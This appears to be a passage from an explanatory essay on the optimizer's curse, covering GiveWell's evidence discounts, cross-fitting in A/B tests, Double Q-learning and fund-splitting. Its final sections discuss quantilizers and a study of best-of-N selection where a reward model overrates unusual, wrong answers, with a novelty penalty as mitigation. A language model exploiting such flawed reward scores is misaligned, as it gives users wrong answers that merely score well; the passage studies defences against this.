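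One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) objected that its recommendations all make sense in standard Bayesian terms, and asked how anyone could adjust for the optimizer's curse without using probabilities at least implicitly. Another pointed out that comparing several models doesn't avoid selection. If you choose the programme that looks good under the most models, that number will tend to be too high as well.

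In the charity simulation, correcting with a prior that was wrong by a factor of two in either direction still saved many more lives than not correcting. But a prior that was a hundred times too wide would make both factors almost 1 and change practically nothing. This suggests that a guessed prior can be useful for comparing health programmes that resemble ones with known results, but helps little when the guesses span a factor of a hundred.

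### How GiveWell discounts its evidence

According to GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026), it directed over $400 million to programmes in the previous year, and it relies heavily on estimates of their cost-effectiveness. In response to the 2019 post, GiveWell said it had looked for a quantitative adjustment and found no promising one.

In 2022, Noah Haber's essay "GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem" won a first prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. Haber recommended giving every input in the cost-effectiveness models a probability distribution, then ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the result. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* adds that such distributions would allow explicit Bayesian adjustments.

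In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), GiveWell explains why it prefers to discount individual inputs by judgement. The largest discount applies to deworming. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their later income by 10 to 11 per cent. Nobody has replicated this result, and it seems implausibly large given the trial's smaller effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. GiveWell had considered an effect of about 1 per cent plausible, and the trial moved its best guess to about 1.4 per cent. GiveWell therefore multiplies the trial's result by 0.13.

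This multiplier differs from the shrinkage factor because GiveWell shrinks the result towards 1 per cent rather than zero. Moving the estimate from 1 to 1.4 per cent gives the trial a weight of only about 4 per cent. In the normal model, that weight would be right if the trial's typical error were about five times the spread of plausible effects. By contrast, GiveWell takes the results for seasonal malaria medicine largely at face value, because they come from several well-conducted trials that broadly agree.

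GiveWell argues that ranking by a low percentile would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because it has already discounted their inputs. It also finds inputs easier to judge than final results. Its researchers have some idea how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes, but much less idea how cost-effective a deworming programme should be.

The charity simulation supports GiveWell's further objection that a fixed percentile may not match what people should believe. Without shrinkage, the best-looking poorly measured programme has an average estimate of 388 and a typical error of 200, so its 20th percentile is about 220. The well-measured programme's is about 152, so the cautious rule would still favour the worse programme. After shrinkage, the 20th percentile is about 2 for the poorly measured programme and 118 for the well-measured one. The rule now favours the better programme, but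 it treats the poorly measured one as almost worthless even though it saves 78 lives on average.

When discounting depends on judgement, researchers can forget to do it. GiveWell found that it had been taking very noisy tests of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide at face value. It had therefore reduced the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59 per cent in Chad but only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria, and it may have sent too little money to Chad. One remedy it suggests is to shrink each country's figure towards the regional average.

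titotal doubts that GiveWell's approach is enough, because it seems to adjust each programme separately without allowing for the later selection among them. By the proof above, this selection causes no bias if each estimate is already a correct posterior mean. titotal's concern is justified only to the extent that the discounts are wrong, and GiveWell says it can't check most of them because it never observes the true effects.

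Since 2025, GiveWell has published "lookbacks", which compare what some grants achieved with what it expected. In one of them, it found that a 2023 grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was about as cost-effective as first estimated. A speaker in GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) described such systematic comparisons as extremely rare among funders. If GiveWell's discounts are correct, its forecasts should be right on average across many grants, but individual grants could still do much better or worse than forecast, so testing the discounts will take many lookbacks.

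### Measuring the winner again

An employer who can't specify a prior can use a second measurement instead. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if you choose on one measure and forecast with another, the average surprise is zero, provided the second measure is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first's. The method works because selection inflates only the measure used to choose.

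Holding back part of the data to forecast the winner's ability makes the choice worse. Suppose the ten applicants' test consists of two halves, each with an error variance of 2, so that their average has an error variance of 1. If the employer chooses the applicant with the highest average, the winner's expected ability is 1.09. If the employer chooses on the first half alone and uses the second for the forecast, the forecast is unbiased, but the winner's expected ability falls to 0.89.

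The second half gives an unbiased forecast only if the employer doesn't use it to make the choice. If the employer chooses on the average of both halves and then uses the second half as the forecast, that forecast will overstate the winner's ability by 1.09, the same amount as the average does.

The same principle can improve a learning algorithm. In Q-learning, a system learns the value of each action by trial and error. It updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the actions available next, so if an action looks best because its value was overestimated by chance, the actions leading to it are overestimated too. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates based on separate data, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value. In his experiments, it learned faster than Q-learning.

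### When correction is worthwhile

In simulated experiments by Berman and colleagues, how well a correction worked depended on the true difference between the two versions. They expressed this difference as Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The following figures, calculated from their model, are for 100 people split equally between the two versions. The overestimate is in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

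| Cohen's d | Winner's average overestimate | Chance of choosing the worse version with all the data | Chance with half of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | Neither is worse | Neither is worse |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 0.8 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 0.2% |

Correction is most useful when the versions are nearly equal. In that case, Berman and colleagues recommend cross-fitting to remove bias from the forecast. The analyst chooses a version using one half of the data and measures it on the other half, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. When the versions differ more, with d at 0.8, Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected average, because there is almost no bias to remove and a correction mainly adds noise.

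They also ran a simulation based on data from Optimizely, a platform for online experiments. About 82 per cent of the versions had no effect, and each experiment compared two to ten versions on 5,700 visitors. Cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts when there were few versions, but shrinkage and other methods became more competitive as the number grew. The uncorrected averages did best throughout for choosing which version to adopt.

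A correction can lead to a worse decision. Removing the bias usually makes the estimate less precise, and a company with a well-tested product may then be unable to tell whether a truly better version is worth adopting. Berman and colleagues therefore also developed a way to calculate confidence intervals that stay accurate whether the versions are nearly equal or far apart.

### Cutting every estimate and spreading the money

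A simpler correction is to lower every estimate by the same amount. In a model like titotal's, with 30 poorly measured programmes, an evaluator would have to subtract about 350 lives per million dollars to make the winner's forecast right on average. About 96 per cent of all the estimates would then be too low. The ranking would stay the same, so the evaluator would still fund the same programme.

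Spreading the money over several programmes also reduces the disappointment, but it usually lowers the expected benefit too. The table shows the expected results for the same 30 programmes if the evaluator divides the money equally among those with the highest estimates.

| Programmes funded | Average estimate | Average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 457 | 91 | 365 |
| 3 | 375 | 75 | 300 |
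| 5 | 323 | 65 | 259 |

The runners-up have less flattering errors than the winner, but they are also worse on average. (There can be other reasons to fund several programmes, for example if the best one can't use all the money.)

Spreading the money can save more lives if a few estimates are much less reliable than the rest and nobody knows which. Suppose 29 programmes have a typical error of 50 and one has a typical error of 500. The unreliable programme ranks first about a third of the time. Funding only the top programme saves about 130 lives per million dollars, while splitting the money between the top two saves about 140, because the second programme is usually reliable. If the evaluator could identify the unreliable programme, shrinking its estimate would work better than either.

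### Picking at random from the top

Selecting less strictly can also limit the damage from unknown errors. A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a set of options that are safe to choose from at random. It keeps the top fraction f by score and picks one of those at random.

This limits the expected overestimate even if nobody knows which scores are wrong. Let c be the average overestimate in the starting set, with underestimates counted as zero. A quantilizer is at most 1/f times as likely to pick any given option as a random draw from the whole set would be. Therefore

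expected overestimate of the chosen option ≤ c / f

In the faulty-file example, one score in 1,000 is 6 points too high, so c is 0.006. Picking at random from the top 1 per cent limits the expected overestimate to 0.6 points. The actual expected overestimate is almost exactly that, because nearly all the faulty files are in the top 1 per cent and make up a tenth of it.

The next table shows the expected ability of the person hired from 1,000 applicants. In the first case, ability and error are both normal with a variance of 1. In the second, the test is exact except for the faulty files.

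| Selection rule | Normal errors | Faulty files |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Random pick from the top 1 per cent | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Random pick from the top 10 per cent | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Softer selection helps a lot with rare, very large errors, but it wastes information when errors are normally distributed, because a higher score then always means higher expected ability. An employer who knew the size and frequency of the clerical mistakes could do better still by ranking applicants on their posterior means, which would give an expected ability of about 3.1. A quantilizer is useful to someone who suspects large errors but can't describe them well enough to calculate posterior means.

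The fraction is hard to set. In the faulty-file case, an employer who moved from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent would hire better people, and might conclude that stricter selection would be better still. But hiring only the top scorer would lower the expected ability by a full point. The bound could prevent this mistake, but only if the employer had a good estimate of c.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

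A quantilizer treats all the options in its top fraction alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to detect which high scores are unreliable. They study best-of-N selection, where the reward model can be badly wrong about unusual answers.

One correction uses a second, smaller network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal response to typical answers. Its prediction error is larger for answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error indicates how unusual an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and chooses the answer with the highest result.

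Yu and colleagues tested this on a small, 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the second network only on answers to school mathematics problems, but also applied it to harder mathematics and to a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. In each cell below, the first figure is the highest percentage of correct answers at any N, and the second is the percentage at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
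|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tasks. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. But on the two harder tasks, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. The reward model's scores on those tasks were so misleading that a correction could only partly make up for them.

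The penalty can improve the choice because it adds information that the score doesn't contain. Yu and colleagues prove this in a simplified model where true value and error are independent and normally distributed. Shrinking the scores in that model would leave the ranking unchanged, but the penalty can change it, since it measures how far each answer departs from the typical ones in exactly the respects that cause the reward model's errors. Among answers with equal scores, the penalty favours those with less room for error. As N grows, the difference in value between the chosen answer and the best available one approaches zero as a fraction of the best answer's value.

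Real penalties detect unreliable scores imperfectly. When the second network had to imitate a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy on school mathematics at N = 512 never rose above 75 per cent, against 81 per cent with the original method. A second network that imitated too well also worked less well, because it could reproduce the response even to unusual answers, so the penalty no longer detected them.
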